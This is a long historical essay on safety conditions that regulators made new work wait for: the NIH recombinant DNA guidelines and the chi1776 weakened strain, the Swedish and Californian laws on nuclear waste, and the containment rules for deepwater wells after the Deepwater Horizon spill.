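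The EK2 standard made a small accident very safe. NIH's experts thought that a worker might accidentally swallow a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a worker swallowed 1,000, the chance that any of them would preserve the foreign DNA was at most about one in 100,000. A large spill was riskier because a litre of dense *E. coli* culture can hold around a trillion cells, and up to 10,000 of them could preserve the DNA even if the culture met the standard. Laboratories therefore needed physical barriers as well.

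The biochemist Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, set out the required combinations. These are some of them for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert a mixture of all the fragments of an organism's DNA:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment | Possible without a weakened strain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 | No |
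| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 | No |
| Adult fish, amphibians and reptiles | P2 with EK2 | No |
| Embryos of fish, amphibians and reptiles | P2 with EK1 | Yes |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 | Yes |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 | Yes |

The guidelines set looser requirements for researchers who knew more about the DNA they were inserting. For example, a shotgun experiment with bird DNA required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. If the researchers first purified the fragment they wanted to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step, to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. With the second option, they could start before anyone had certified a weakened strain.

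Invention & Technology says that most laboratories could at first work only with DNA from amphibians, fish and invertebrates. Singer's summary implies a tighter limit for shotgun experiments, since DNA from adult fish and amphibians also required an EK2 host.

### Building chi1776

Curtiss's strain was a version of K-12 called chi1776. A geneticist can weaken a bacterium by disabling genes that it needs in nature, then supply what is missing in the laboratory. The draft *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes such a "safer host" and a test that deprives it of thymine, a component of DNA, and diaminopimelic acid, which bacteria use in their cell walls. The tester adds other bacteria that could help the plasmid spread, then tracks a marker gene to see whether the gene survives in any of them.

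A weakened strain might recover its strength through a chance mutation. Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, describes guarding against this by deleting a gene or damaging the same function twice where possible, so that a single mutation cannot easily restore the function.

Developing the weakened strains took longer than expected. Participants at Asilomar had promised them "in the near future", but a year later the proposed guidelines still described EK2 systems as expected "shortly". Curtiss applied for a first patent on September 27, 1976, and by January 1977, nearly two years after Asilomar, NIH had certified chi1776 with two plasmids. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so cloning primate DNA still required one of the few P4 laboratories.

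The guidelines gave researchers a strong reason to build these weakened strains, since the most interesting experiments depended on them. In 1976, one adviser wondered whether NIH should go further and allow EK1 systems for only two more years, to force the development of safer ones. This would have made the rule technology-forcing for the whole field, but NIH did not adopt the idea.

Curtiss also sat on the committee that advised NIH's director on certification, so the checking was hardly independent. The strain did prove weak. Several later attempts to establish it in the guts of germ-free rats and mice, where it had no other microbes to compete with, all failed. But chi1776 was awkward to use because it grew slowly, broke easily and did not readily take up plasmids.

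### The San Francisco plasmid

NIH certified plasmids as well as bacteria, and this caused the best-known breach of the guidelines. Several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene. Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had designed a plasmid, pBR322, that was easier to use than its predecessors and probably less likely to spread. In January 1977 the advisory committee approved it provisionally while waiting for more data, and Boyer telephoned the news from Miami.

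Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, began to clone the rat insulin gene with it. He later testified that he had not known that the committee's approval was different from certification by the director. Cook-Deegan's account and the court findings it reproduces give this sequence for 1977:

- **February 4:** Ullrich and his colleagues learned that NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones but went on growing and examining the ones they had.
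- **March 2:** Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene.
- **March 9 to 15:** Howard Goodman, one of the two laboratory heads, discussed the gene with two companies, Eli Lilly and Genentech. His notes include the words "Lay low. Not approved."
- **March 19:** Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. William Rutter, the other laboratory head, had consulted NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, by telephone.
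- **April 18:** NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, and Ullrich then cloned the gene again.
- **May 23:** Rutter and Goodman announced the cloning without mentioning the breach.
- **July 7:** NIH certified pBR322.
- **September 30:** The journal *Science* revealed what had happened.

The researchers waited six weeks after realising their error before they destroyed the material, although the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported their claim that they had destroyed it immediately. They also kept purified DNA from the forbidden clones, according to a federal district court that examined the case in 1995 during a patent dispute. The court found that they had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4, and that the published gene sequences they attributed to pMB9 came from pBR322.

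Walter Gilbert, the main expert witness on the sequences, had led a rival insulin team at Harvard, but Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be due to chance. The district court also held the university's patent unenforceable, but the Federal Circuit reversed that part of the ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997).

The experiment was not dangerous. Later tests suggested that pBR322 was safer than pMB9, so the certification rule had steered Ullrich towards the riskier plasmid. But the system was a poor check on compliance. Rutter testified that he had told Stetten about the breach in a way meant to avoid the need for formal disclosure. The head of the university's biosafety committee heard of it as a rumour, through a technician. The official who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office learned of it when a reporter phoned.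 NIH investigated and took no further action.

Other insulin teams found legal ways to keep going. Genentech worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital who assembled the human insulin gene from chemical building blocks. A synthetic gene could not carry a hidden virus, so it did not need the containment that NIH required for DNA from human tissue. Bacteria carrying the synthetic gene produced human insulin in 1978. Gilbert's team wanted to use natural human DNA, which required a P4 laboratory, so it borrowed one at Porton Down, a British military research site. After several weeks there, the team found that contamination had led it to clone the rat gene instead.

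The rule thus favoured a method that avoided the suspected danger altogether, although the chemists had begun to make genes for other reasons too.

### Why the rules loosened

Curtiss had once wanted to extend the 1974 pause to nearly all gene splicing, but in April 1977 he wrote that inserting foreign DNA into *E. coli* K-12 posed "no danger whatsoever to any human being". His change of mind carried weight because he had started out cautious. He had also applied for a patent on weakened strains, so if anything he stood to lose from looser rules.

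That June, 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded unanimously that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous pathogen. After decades in laboratories, the ordinary strain could no longer colonise the gut. Berg and Cohen added that researchers had grown hundreds of billions of bacteria with recombinant DNA and had seen no sign of harm. This record is weaker evidence than K-12's biology, because researchers had grown many of them under the precautions in question.

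NIH scientists also tried to make a dangerous *E. coli*. In a P4 laboratory, they inserted the complete genes of a virus that easily causes cancer in mice into the bacteria, then exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less effective than the virus itself at infecting mice with the virus.

Scientists lobbied hard in the same years, mainly against new laws. Congress considered 16 bills, some of which proposed prison sentences or fines of $10,000 a day. Several scientific societies asked Congress simply to enact the NIH guidelines, which suggests that in 1977 they feared legislation more than the existing rules. New York's governor vetoed a state bill, Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and the other federal bills stalled.

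In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters writes that the 1976 guidelines lacked a clear procedure for changing them, and that an activist health secretary and members of Congress may also have slowed efforts to relax them. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to call for caution, was complaining about the pace.

The new evidence was good enough to justify looser rules, and pressure from researchers probably helped to get them adopted. Most of the people judging the evidence wanted to do the experiments, which is one reason to doubt their conclusion. Environmental groups pressed for tighter rules, but several of their own scientific advisers, including Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, sided with the researchers.

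The revised guidelines of early 1979 allowed most experiments at P1 or P2. They kept P3 mainly for DNA from sources that caused disease or made toxins, and almost nothing needed P4. Today most research with K-12 is exempt from the guidelines, according to UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines*.

### Complaints about Asilomar

Some critics objected to who had made the rules. Walters defends Asilomar but concedes that its invitation list was narrow and that the meeting was semi-private. Journalists could attend only if they agreed to publish nothing until it was over. The participants mostly discussed how to contain the organisms, which left little time to discuss who should have to prove what.

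The ethicist Daniel Callahan took up that question in 1976, when NIH sought comments on its draft guidelines. He argued that nobody had a moral duty to do the research, while everyone had a duty not to cause harm, so the "worriers" should get the benefit of the doubt. By that standard, he found the guidelines reasonable.

Other scientists thought the rules far too strict. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had helped write them, called the dangers "imaginary". Sydney Brenner, one of Asilomar's leaders, had wanted precautions so tight that nobody could accuse scientists of serving themselves. The strictness backfired with part of the public, who reasoned that work requiring a germ-warfare laboratory must be terribly dangerous. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions hampered research into the actual risks.

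The guidelines also had a large gap, because Congress never extended them to private industry. At first they bound only work that NIH funded. By January 1977, four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had applied them to their own grantees. The National Academies note that they eventually covered every institution with any federal funding. Cambridge, Massachusetts, required all gene splicing in the city to follow them. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted proposals to the NIH committee voluntarily, much as AI developers now make voluntary safety commitments.

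The gap seems to have done no harm. Federal money paid for most of the research in the 1970s, so NIH could threaten to withhold funding from nearly every important researcher. It held up Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months over missing paperwork, although investigators found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission, and NIH ended several of his grants. Such penalties would not have stopped a privately funded laboratory, and if the feared organisms had been possible, one such laboratory could have released them.

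Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. He served on the committee for three terms, so he may be inclined to judge it kindly. Still, the delay did relatively little harm to patients who needed insulin, because they already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

NIH might have shortened the wait by testing the danger sooner. In early 1976 Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, urged NIH to run the most worrying experiments in P4 laboratories and use the results to settle the argument. The mouse virus study was that kind of experiment, but its results appeared in 1979, after NIH had relaxed the rules.

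## Nuclear waste conditions on new reactors in Sweden and California

Sweden and California each required a solution for nuclear waste before new reactors could go ahead, during the same period that American biologists were waiting for a weakened strain of bacteria. Sweden fuelled every reactor its law had delayed, and the last two started in 1985. California's law has kept out new reactors since it passed.

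The waste is mainly used fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. An operator can bury it as it is or send it for *reprocessing*, which separates the uranium and plutonium for reuse and leaves a smaller volume of highly radioactive liquid that still needs disposal. In the mid-1970s no country had a permanent place for either kind of waste, and reactor owners kept their used fuel in pools of water.

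### Sweden's Stipulation Act

In August 1976 Thorbjörn Fälldin, the leader of Sweden's Centre Party, promised to end nuclear power by 1985. He became prime minister that autumn, but in coalition with the Liberals and Conservatives, who both supported nuclear power. Their compromise was the Stipulation Act of April 1977. It barred the owner of a new reactor from loading fuel without the government's permission, and allowed the government to give permission in only two cases, which KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979) sets out in English:

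1. The owner had a contract for reprocessing the fuel, and had shown "how and where" an "absolutely safe" final storage of the resulting waste could be achieved.
2. The owner had shown how and where an absolutely safe final storage of the unreprocessed fuel could be achieved.

The Act covered reactors that already had a licence but had received no fuel before October 8, 1976. Five running reactors therefore escaped it, and seven did not:

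| Reactors | State in April 1977 | Basis for permission to load fuel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barsebäck 2 | Complete | A reprocessing contract alone, under a special exception |
| Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 | Nearly complete | The industry's first disposal plan |
| Ringhals 4 and Forsmark 2 | Under construction | The same plan |
| Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3 | Not yet begun | The industry's third plan, under a later law |

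Barsebäck 2 got an exception because the Liberals and Conservatives would not govern with the Centre Party unless the reactor could start. Its owner had to produce a reprocessing contract within a year or shut it down, but did not have to show that final storage would be absolutely safe.

Refusing a reactor permission to start would also have obliged the state to compensate its owner for what the owner had spent before the Act took effect. Blomstrand (2005) observes in *Svensk kärnenergi*, a history of Swedish nuclear law, that this would have cost the state a great deal.

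### A plan in one year

Sweden's four nuclear utilities set up a joint project called KBS, short for the Swedish words for nuclear fuel safety, in December 1976, when the government had proposed the law but parliament had not yet voted on it. The industry had done relatively little research on this kind of waste before 1973, but KBS could build on a government commission's earlier recommendation to put the waste in tunnels deep in the bedrock.

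KBS published its first plan on December 7, 1977. It chose the reprocessing route and described these steps:

1. A foreign plant reprocesses the fuel and melts the waste into glass, which returns to Sweden in steel cylinders in the 1990s.
2. The cylinders spend about 30 years in an underground store, while the heat they give off falls by half.
3. Workers enclose each cylinder in 100 millimetres of lead and 6 millimetres of titanium.
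4. They lower it into a hole in the floor of a tunnel 500 metres down, packed with sand and clay, and eventually fill the tunnels with the same mixture.

Thirteen reactors running for 30 years would produce about 9,000 cylinders, and the repository would cover roughly one square kilometre.

KBS allowed for the possibility of eventual leaks. It assumed that the metal would keep water out for 1,000 years, by which time the waste would be much less toxic. After that, it relied on the glass, which would dissolve in flowing water at a rate of one millimetre every 3,000 years, and on the clay, which would slow the escaping material.

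The Liberals and Conservatives thought the plan met the Act's requirement that storage be "absolutely safe", but the Centre Party did not. Folkkampanjen's *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, an account by Sweden's anti-nuclear campaign, holds that a completely safe store was technically impossible, so the Act should have stopped every reactor it covered. The literal wording supports this view, because no engineer can prove that a store will pose zero risk for thousands of years. But the Act also described in detail how an owner could get permission, which would have been pointless if nobody ever could. The vague wording probably helped the coalition agree on the law, since one side could expect refusals and the other approvals.

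The Act left the decision to the government. Even Folkkampanjen concedes that ministers had the legal right to decide what was safe. Cramér, Stendahl and Erhag (2010), in *Ansvarstagande i kärnbränslecykelns slutsteg*, reached a similar conclusion about the law that replaced the Act. Under that law, the government rather than a court has the last word on safety, and they call the question simply a political one.

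There was less room to dispute that a plan was enough. The notes to the bill called for the form of the waste, the design of the store and the means of transport in enough detail to evaluate their safety, but did not require the store to be built first. It was harder to settle what the word "where" required. KBS had drilled to about 500 metres at three places, but only to show that Sweden had suitable rock. It stressed that it was not looking for a site to propose.

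### The political boreholes

The State Power Board, which owned Ringhals 3, relied on the first KBS plan in its application to load fuel. While the application was pending, Johansson (1978) noted in *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants* that the reactor already had its approvals under the older atomic energy and radiation laws, so only the Stipulation Act was delaying it.

The cabinet put off the decision several times. At the end of September 1978 it refused to let Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 start, because KBS had not shown that a large enough body of suitable rock existed. It accepted everything else in the plan, and the reactors could start if more drilling satisfied the Nuclear Power Inspectorate. Centre Party members across the country saw this as a surrender, and on October 5 Fälldin's government resigned. A Liberal minority government took over.

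The new drilling took place at Sternö, on the south coast. The inspectorate lacked geologists, so a special group of eight supervised the work, and by Folkkampanjen's account seven of them concluded that the rock was unsuitable. On March 27, 1979, after a twelve-hour debate, the inspectorate's board still approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled. Most of the board's members were politicians, and they reasoned that the importance of the rock "must not be exaggerated" if the other barriers worked.

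Folkkampanjen was a party to the dispute, but *Model or Muddle?*, a later and also critical history of Swedish waste policy, gives the same account of the undrilled rock. Both say that the plan needed rock without cracks, whereas KBS's own summary sets the weaker requirement of low permeability. The board's reasoning about barriers was also respectable engineering, since several barriers are used so that one can make up for another. Still, the government had refused permission because evidence about the rock was missing, and the board then approved a piece of rock for which the evidence was still missing, in effect treating the absence of bad results as a good result.

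By then the Act had delayed Ringhals 3 for about fifteen months after the first KBS report. The day after the board's vote, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Sweden's political parties agreed to hold a referendum, and parliament banned fuelling any more reactors until it was over. This second delay was unrelated to waste. According to Cramér and colleagues, the state compensated the power companies for it but never paid any compensation under the Stipulation Act.

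The referendum of March 23, 1980 offered three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Two, with nearly identical wording on the reactors, would finish all twelve reactors in the programme and run them for their useful lives. Together they received 58 percent of the vote. The third, which received 38.6 percent, would have left the six unfuelled reactors idle and closed the others within ten years. Parliament then allowed all twelve to run and set a 2010 deadline for closing the last one, which it later dropped.

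### Copper, clay and rock

The industry never carried out the reprocessing plan that had won permission for four reactors. Reprocessing was expensive while uranium remained cheap, it produced plutonium that someone might use in weapons, and it still left waste to bury. In 1983 the industry published a third plan, KBS-3, for burying used fuel without reprocessing it.

A new nuclear law replaced the Stipulation Act in 1984. Birgitta Dahl, the energy minister, said the old Act had locked waste policy in place, and she wanted to change that. The new law required reactor owners to run a research programme and submit it for review every three years, but let them load fuel before making a final choice of disposal method. The government approved the last two reactors that June on the basis of KBS-3 and the promise of further research.

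KBS-3 is still the basis of the Swedish design, which has three barriers:

- Copper canisters about five metres long hold the used fuel and keep water away from it.
- Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, surrounds each canister. It limits the movement of water and slows any radioactive material that escapes.
- About 470 metres of rock separate the canisters from the surface.

The most serious scientific dispute has been about the copper canisters. SKB, the waste company owned by the reactor operators, said that copper corrodes very slowly in groundwater without oxygen gas. From 2007, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published experiments in which water corroded copper even when no oxygen gas was present. In 2018 the environmental court told the government that it could not support the project without better evidence about the canisters, while the radiation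 safety authority recommended approval. The government approved the project in 2022, after SKB had submitted more material.

Finding a site took even longer. Drilling teams met fierce local protests in the 1980s, and SKB eventually looked for municipalities willing to host the site. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark over Oskarshamn, mainly because the large cracks in Forsmark's rock were further apart. Rock quality, which the inspectorate's board had played down in 1979, helped decide the site.

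SKB applied for a licence in 2011. The government approved the repository on January 27, 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Sweden breaks ground for used fuel repository*, and the environmental court issued the permit in October 2024. Work above ground began in January 2025. In June 2025, ANS's *Sweden's SKB awards early contract for repository construction* reported that SKB could not start mining until the radiation safety authority approved its safety analysis, and that the mining would take just over eight years. The first canisters are expected to go in at the end of the 2030s, according to Vattenfall's *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel*. That would be about sixty years after the Stipulation Act.

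In 2026 the repository is therefore still under construction and holds no fuel. The used fuel is kept in a central pool store at Oskarshamn, which opened in 1985. Six of the twelve reactors have run for decades and closed. Regeringskansliet's *Sweden's seventh national report under the Joint Convention* (2020) lists six reactors for operation beyond 2020, the same six that had not yet been loaded with fuel at the time of the referendum.

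### California's condition

California's legislature passed its own nuclear bills in June 1976 as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, an initiative that would have put much harsher limits on nuclear power. Voters rejected the initiative shortly afterward by about two to one.

Under the new law, the California Energy Commission could not certify a new nuclear plant until it found that a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste existed and that the responsible federal agency had approved it. The legislature could then reject the finding. Plants already under construction at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre were exempt and later opened.

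California's condition was stricter than Sweden's because it required a demonstrated disposal method, but it did not require a working repository. The law expressly allowed the commission to make its finding before disposal facilities were available. In principle, a federal licence for a well-tested design might have been enough.

In 1978 the commission found that no such technology existed. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant near Blythe that year, after the legislature declined to exempt the plant.

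Two other utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, challenged the law in court, arguing that only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear plants. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with that principle but upheld the law. Justice White wrote that a moratorium based on safety concerns would have been invalid. California, however, had argued that if nobody would take the used fuel, storage pools could fill up and force reactors to close, which would make their electricity expensive and unreliable. That was an economic reason, and states had always decided what kinds of power plant they needed.

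White declined to look for a hidden motive. He thought it would be pointless, since a state could stop new reactors anyway by refusing them on economic grounds. So the best-known American rule that makes reactors wait for safe waste disposal is not legally a safety rule, and it would have been struck down as one.

### Why Washington never met it

In 1976 federal planners hoped to open a repository by 1985. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which became law in January 1983, required the government to begin taking used fuel in 1998. In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, over the state's strong objections. The department applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped paying for the work.

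The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and repositories, never ruled on Yucca Mountain. Its staff finished their safety review in 2015 and found that the design met most requirements, but that the Department of Energy lacked the necessary land and water rights. The remaining obstacles were thus largely political and legal.

In 1984 the NRC said it was reasonably confident that a repository would be available by 2007 to 2009, and on that basis it kept licensing new reactors in the rest of the country. The prediction was wrong, and the used fuel is still at the plants. The NRC's approach was weaker than the Swedish condition because it relied on a forecast about the government's own programme, whereas Sweden had at least required a detailed design from the companies that wanted to deploy reactors.

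In California, supporters of new reactors have tried to change the condition. In 2025, Assemblymember Joaquin Arambula introduced AB 305, a bill to exempt small modular reactors, which are built largely in factories. These reactors also produce used fuel, so the exemption would waive the condition without bringing disposal any closer.

### Forcing technology or banning reactors

There is a fairly good case that the Swedish Act was technology forcing. Owners of nearly finished reactors had a strong reason to act, and within a year they had turned a commission's outline into a detailed engineering proposal. The project grew into a decades-long research programme, and Finland adopted the KBS-3 design for its own repository. The Act probably made the industry pay attention to an existing idea sooner.

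However, the Act only forced reactor owners to produce a plan, and gave them no further reason to build anything once their reactors had permission. The pressure to build had to come from other laws. Since the early 1980s, reactor owners have paid a fee on the electricity they produce into a fund for waste disposal, and the reviews every three years have kept the research going. This resembles the waiver in the ferry example, and Sweden at least kept its companies working on disposal after their reactors had started. It also accepted the risk that the first plan was wrong, and the plan's makers decided within six years that it was.

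California's law did not force the development of any technology. It put pressure on the state's utilities, but the federal government had to supply and approve the disposal method, and it lost nothing when a Californian plant did not open.

California's condition has worked as a ban, although it may not have started as one. In 1976 a legislator could reasonably have believed that the federal government would meet the condition in about ten years. As the wait lengthened, opponents of nuclear power could keep the ban without winning a vote for it, because supporters had to change the law to end it. In Sweden the condition acted as a ban only while the cabinet could not agree, and the prospect of paying compensation for idle reactors gave ministers a reason to settle the matter.

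The effect of California's ban is hard to estimate. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978 even in states without such a law, because construction had become very expensive and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. California would probably have built few new reactors over the next few decades even without the ban. The waste condition matters more now that companies want to build reactors again.

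## Well containment after the Deepwater Horizon spill

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government did not let operators drill new deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico until they showed they could stop a blowout on the sea floor. Unlike California's utilities, the oil companies could build or hire what they needed, and the first satisfied the regulator about four months after the government set the condition.

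### A well that nobody could close

A *blowout* is an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. During drilling, a heavy fluid called drilling mud fills the well, and its weight holds back the oil and gas below. If the mud fails to hold them back, the crew's last defence is the *blowout preventer*, a tall stack of valves and hydraulic rams on top of the well. In deep water it usually sits on the sea floor, where only remotely operated vehicles can reach it.

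On April 20, 2010, oil and gas broke through a cement barrier in BP's Macondo well, off Louisiana, and rose nearly 5,000 feet from the sea floor to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people. The blowout preventer had five rams, but only one could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well completely, and it failed. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes how engineers tried to close the rams from outside. For nearly ten days they tried to operate one ram through a control panel that was connected to a different one, because Transocean, the rig's owner, had changed the plumbing without properly recording it.

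The only proven alternative was a relief well, which meets the first well far underground so that engineers can plug it with cement. BP expected that to take about 100 days and improvised in the meantime. It lowered a steel dome over a leak, but gas and cold water formed ice-like crystals that made the dome float. Pumping heavy mud into the well from above also failed. Finally, BP fitted a *capping stack*, a device similar to a blowout preventer but smaller, which goes on top of a well after a blowout. On July 15 the cap stopped the oil for the first time in 87 days, after about 4.9 million barrels had escaped. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that few capping stacks existed when the well blew out.

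Closing the cap was risky too. If the blowout had damaged the well's steel lining, the trapped oil could burst through the surrounding rock and out of the seabed, where the cap could not contain it. BP and the government had agreed that a pressure above 7,500 pounds per square inch would suggest the well was sound, and a pressure below 6,000 would suggest it was badly damaged. The first readings were just over 6,600. The government's science advisers wanted to reopen the well that evening, but the agreed plan allowed it to stay shut for 24 hours at pressures between the two thresholds. Overnight, Paul Hsieh, a government scientist working from a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure curve, found an explanation that did not involve a serious leak, and the well stayed shut.

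### From a pause to a gate

The formal ban and the containment condition followed one another:

- **May 28, 2010:** Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. The Minerals Management Service's *Notice to Lessees and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2010) applied the order to water deeper than 500 feet. It exempted relief wells and some work on existing wells.
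- **June 22:** A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium after companies that served the offshore industry sued. On July 8 an appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, because it saw no sign that drilling was about to resume.
- **July 12:** Salazar replaced the order with a new one that lasted until November 30. It defined deepwater drilling by the type of equipment, not by depth.
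- **October 12:** Salazar lifted the suspension seven weeks early.
- **November 8:** The department issued a notice, NTL 2010-N10, saying that it would assess whether each operator could contain a subsea blowout.
- **February 28, 2011:** The regulator issued the first deepwater drilling permit since the explosion.

The July order paused certain offshore permitting and drilling until a set date. In the Interior Department's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar gave three reasons: nobody yet knew what had caused the accident, the industry could not contain another one, and the Macondo response was using most of the available clean-up equipment. BP had told the government in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day from the surface, but by early July its skimmers had averaged less than 900.

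Salazar considered exempting lower-risk drilling that met defined safety criteria, which would have been a gate, but he rejected the idea because he did not yet know what the criteria should be. He also wrote that it might not be necessary to wait for the industry to finish building its containment system. If he had let the order expire, companies could have resumed drilling in December without a containment system.

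In October the Interior Department ended the ban with its *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, but told the regulator not to approve a deepwater well until its operator had "written and enforceable commitments" that containment equipment would be available promptly. The operator's chief executive also had to certify that the company was following the rules. Deepwater drilling remained almost at a standstill for another four and a half months, about as long as the bans had lasted.

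### What a company had to show

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) had replaced the Minerals Management Service as the regulator in June. BOEMRE's *Approval Requirements for Activities That Involve the Use of a Subsea Blowout Preventer* required companies to plan for a fire or explosion that had forced everyone off the rig and toppled it, with no drilling mud left in the well. Companies had to explain how they would clear the wreckage and cap the well or capture the oil, and which ships and underwater vehicles they would use.

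Companies also had to show whether their wells could survive being capped, which had been a concern with the Deepwater Horizon well on the night of July 15. The regulator and the industry developed a software tool to check each design. By early 2012 companies had strengthened their designs at least 12 times because of its results, according to GAO, which made those wells safer without anyone having to use a cap.

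Two non-profit consortia supplied most of the equipment:

| | Marine Well Containment Company | Helix Well Containment Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members in early 2012 | 10, including ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell | 24, of various sizes |
| Members' place in the Gulf | Drilled about 70% of deepwater wells in 2007–2009 | Made up about 80% of deepwater operators |
| Organisation | A separate company that its members own equally | A group built around one contractor's equipment, some of it used at Macondo |
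| Capping stacks | One, rated for 15,000 pounds per square inch | Two, rated for 10,000 and 15,000 |

A typical capping stack is about 30 feet tall and weighs around 100 tons. A ship lowers it onto the blowout preventer or the top of the well, where it forms a tight seal. At first, oil keeps flowing through outlets in its sides, which the crew slowly closes one by one. If the well is too weak to be closed off, pipes carry the oil from the outlets to ships on the surface until a relief well is ready.

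The regulator said it would accept any technology that did the same job, but every plan it approved included a capping stack. The consortia mostly adapted parts that the industry already used, so the condition led to little new technology. But it did make companies pay to keep expensive equipment in storage for an accident they did not expect. The largest oil companies had committed $1 billion to a containment system by October 2010. Sharing equipment mattered more to smaller operators, which could not have paid for an effort like BP's on their own.

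### The first permit

The first permit went to Noble Energy, for an unfinished well in 6,500 feet of water about 70 miles southeast of Venice, Louisiana. Noble had started drilling it four days before the Macondo explosion and had stopped in June. According to BOEMRE (2011), the permit let Noble drill a bypass around the plugs it had left in the original hole, and Noble had a contract to use the Helix group's capping stack. Bailey noted in Petroleum News that, according to media reports, BP owned most of the prospect.

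AFP reported in *US awards first deepwater permit post-Gulf spill* (2011) that Noble's worst case was a spill of 69,700 barrels a day. The consortia later said their ships could handle up to 60,000 barrels a day. In the worst case, Noble would probably have needed to shut the well completely, so the strength of the well's design mattered as much as the cap.

Noble had applied on October 15 and waited four and a half months. Before the spill, permits had taken about two weeks. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote on February 17, 2011, that the government had "an untended pile" of applications where there should have been a queue. He ordered it to decide five of them within 30 days. The government blamed strained resources and the new rules. In May the court held that the government had begun issuing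 permits "plainly because of this lawsuit", although the appeals court had by then suspended Feldman's February order.

The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Noble's permit was not one of the five. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over drilling permits in October 2011, dates the first successful demonstration of containment to mid-February 2011. Before then, a faster regulator could mostly have refused applications sooner. Earlier refusals would still have helped companies decide whether to keep an idle rig in the Gulf. Ensco, a rig owner, had already sent one to French Guiana.

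Once the equipment was ready, approvals came fairly quickly. By the time BP received its first new permit later in 2011, BSEE had approved 165 permits for 46 deepwater wells that needed subsea containment.

### Rules by notice

Drilling companies also objected to how the department was changing the rules. A federal agency normally has to propose a binding regulation and consider public comments, while a notice can take effect at once. The Interior Department's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Implementation of Stronger Safety Requirements* (2010) lists the new checks on blowout preventers that the department demanded through a notice in June 2010. That October, the court in Ensco's case found that the department had overstepped its authority in enforcing new safety requirements, according to Law360's *ENSCO Offshore Company v. Salazar et al*.

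The containment notice came about three weeks later. The Interior Department (2010) presented it as guidance that clarified current regulations, and BOEMRE denied that its own instructions added any requirement. Existing regulations partly supported this, since they already told operators to plan for containment equipment and to certify that they could respond to a worst-case spill "to the maximum extent practicable". But BP had drilled Macondo under those same regulations, with an exploration plan that named only a relief well as a way to stop a blowout at its source. In practice, the regulator's new interpretation was an added requirement for companies waiting for permits.

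### What the wait cost

Estimates of the moratorium's economic harm differed widely. A federal report in September 2010 found that the moratorium might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, according to WBUR's *Feds* (2010). But it found no net job loss in the region, partly because BP was spending so much on the clean-up. The Interior Department had earlier suggested that losses could reach 23,000 jobs. The economist Joseph Mason of Louisiana State University estimated that more than 19,500 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity would be lost over six months. API, the oil industry's lobby, promoted his figures in *New Study* (2010). According to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, Louisiana officials criticised the federal report's methods and complained that the government had done the analysis only after imposing the ban.

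The federal finding of no net loss is a poor measure of the moratorium's economic effect, because it counts clean-up jobs that the spill would have created without the ban. Both main estimates also cover only the six-month moratorium, not the wait for permits afterwards. The whole delay, from the first order to Noble's permit, lasted nine months. At Mason's rate, that would be about $7.5 billion in lost activity, which overstates the true loss because the oil could still be extracted later.

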